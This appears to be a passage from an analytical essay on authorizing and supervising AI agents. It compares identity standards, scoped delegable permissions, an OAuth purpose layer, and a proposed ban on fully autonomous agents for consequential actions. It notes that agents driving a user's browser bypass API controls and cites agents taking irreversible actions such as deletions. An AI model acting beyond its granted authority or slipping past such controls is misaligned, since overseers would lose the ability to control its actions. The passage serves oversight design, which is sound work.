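| Keep fully autonomous agents away from consequential actions | A person has to be supervising if the query counts as consequential | The shop gives up some overnight work and relies on the supervisor's attention |

South argues for using existing standards. If every vendor invents its own identity system for agents, developers will have to build the same connections repeatedly, and each system will have its own security flaws. Companies also already know how to run central sign-in and policy services. But South concedes that the field needs new automated ways to verify that an agent's actions still match its goals.

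That concession brings South close to Bucci and colleagues, who want a single layer, compatible with every protocol, to handle purpose and the principal's situation. They describe it as an addition to OAuth, not a replacement. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile could deliver the layer's signals, but no standard specifies where those signals come from. Their case for the layer is persuasive for long-running work, but it rests mostly on reasoning, and the layer has been tested far less than OAuth, which is in daily use.

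Narrow permissions depend least on other systems being available, because a service can often check them without calling a central server. They also limit the damage from errors that nobody predicted. Bucci and colleagues consider UCAN and a similar format called ZCAP the leading candidates for passing authority along a chain. They warn against banning such transfers, because people then share their credentials. Neither format tracks whether a task is over or whether the principal can still intervene. Someone also has to know how narrow to make the permission, which is easy for access to one printer but hard for an open-ended investigation.

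These three approaches can work together. A narrow permission can limit the damage, a task record can end that permission early, and AuthZEN can carry the authorization request between them. All three fail when an agent operates the engineer's own browser because, as South notes, such an agent bypasses controls built for APIs.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend the strongest form of the fourth position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The shop's agent might not meet this definition because it can't change its gateway, so a supporter of the other three positions could accept their conclusion.

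They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Their argument is strongest for actions like responding to that alarm, where a mistake is irreversible and nobody can write down every relevant fact beforehand, and weaker for frequent decisions. The people in 1980 had independent evidence to consult, unlike Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command based only on the prompt.

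A ban limited to consequential actions would still need a rule for recognising them. That rule would have to cover cases like Railway's in April 2026, where people could undo a deletion made by one route but not by another. The ban would also need an exception for urgent actions, such as cutting off a compromised laptop.
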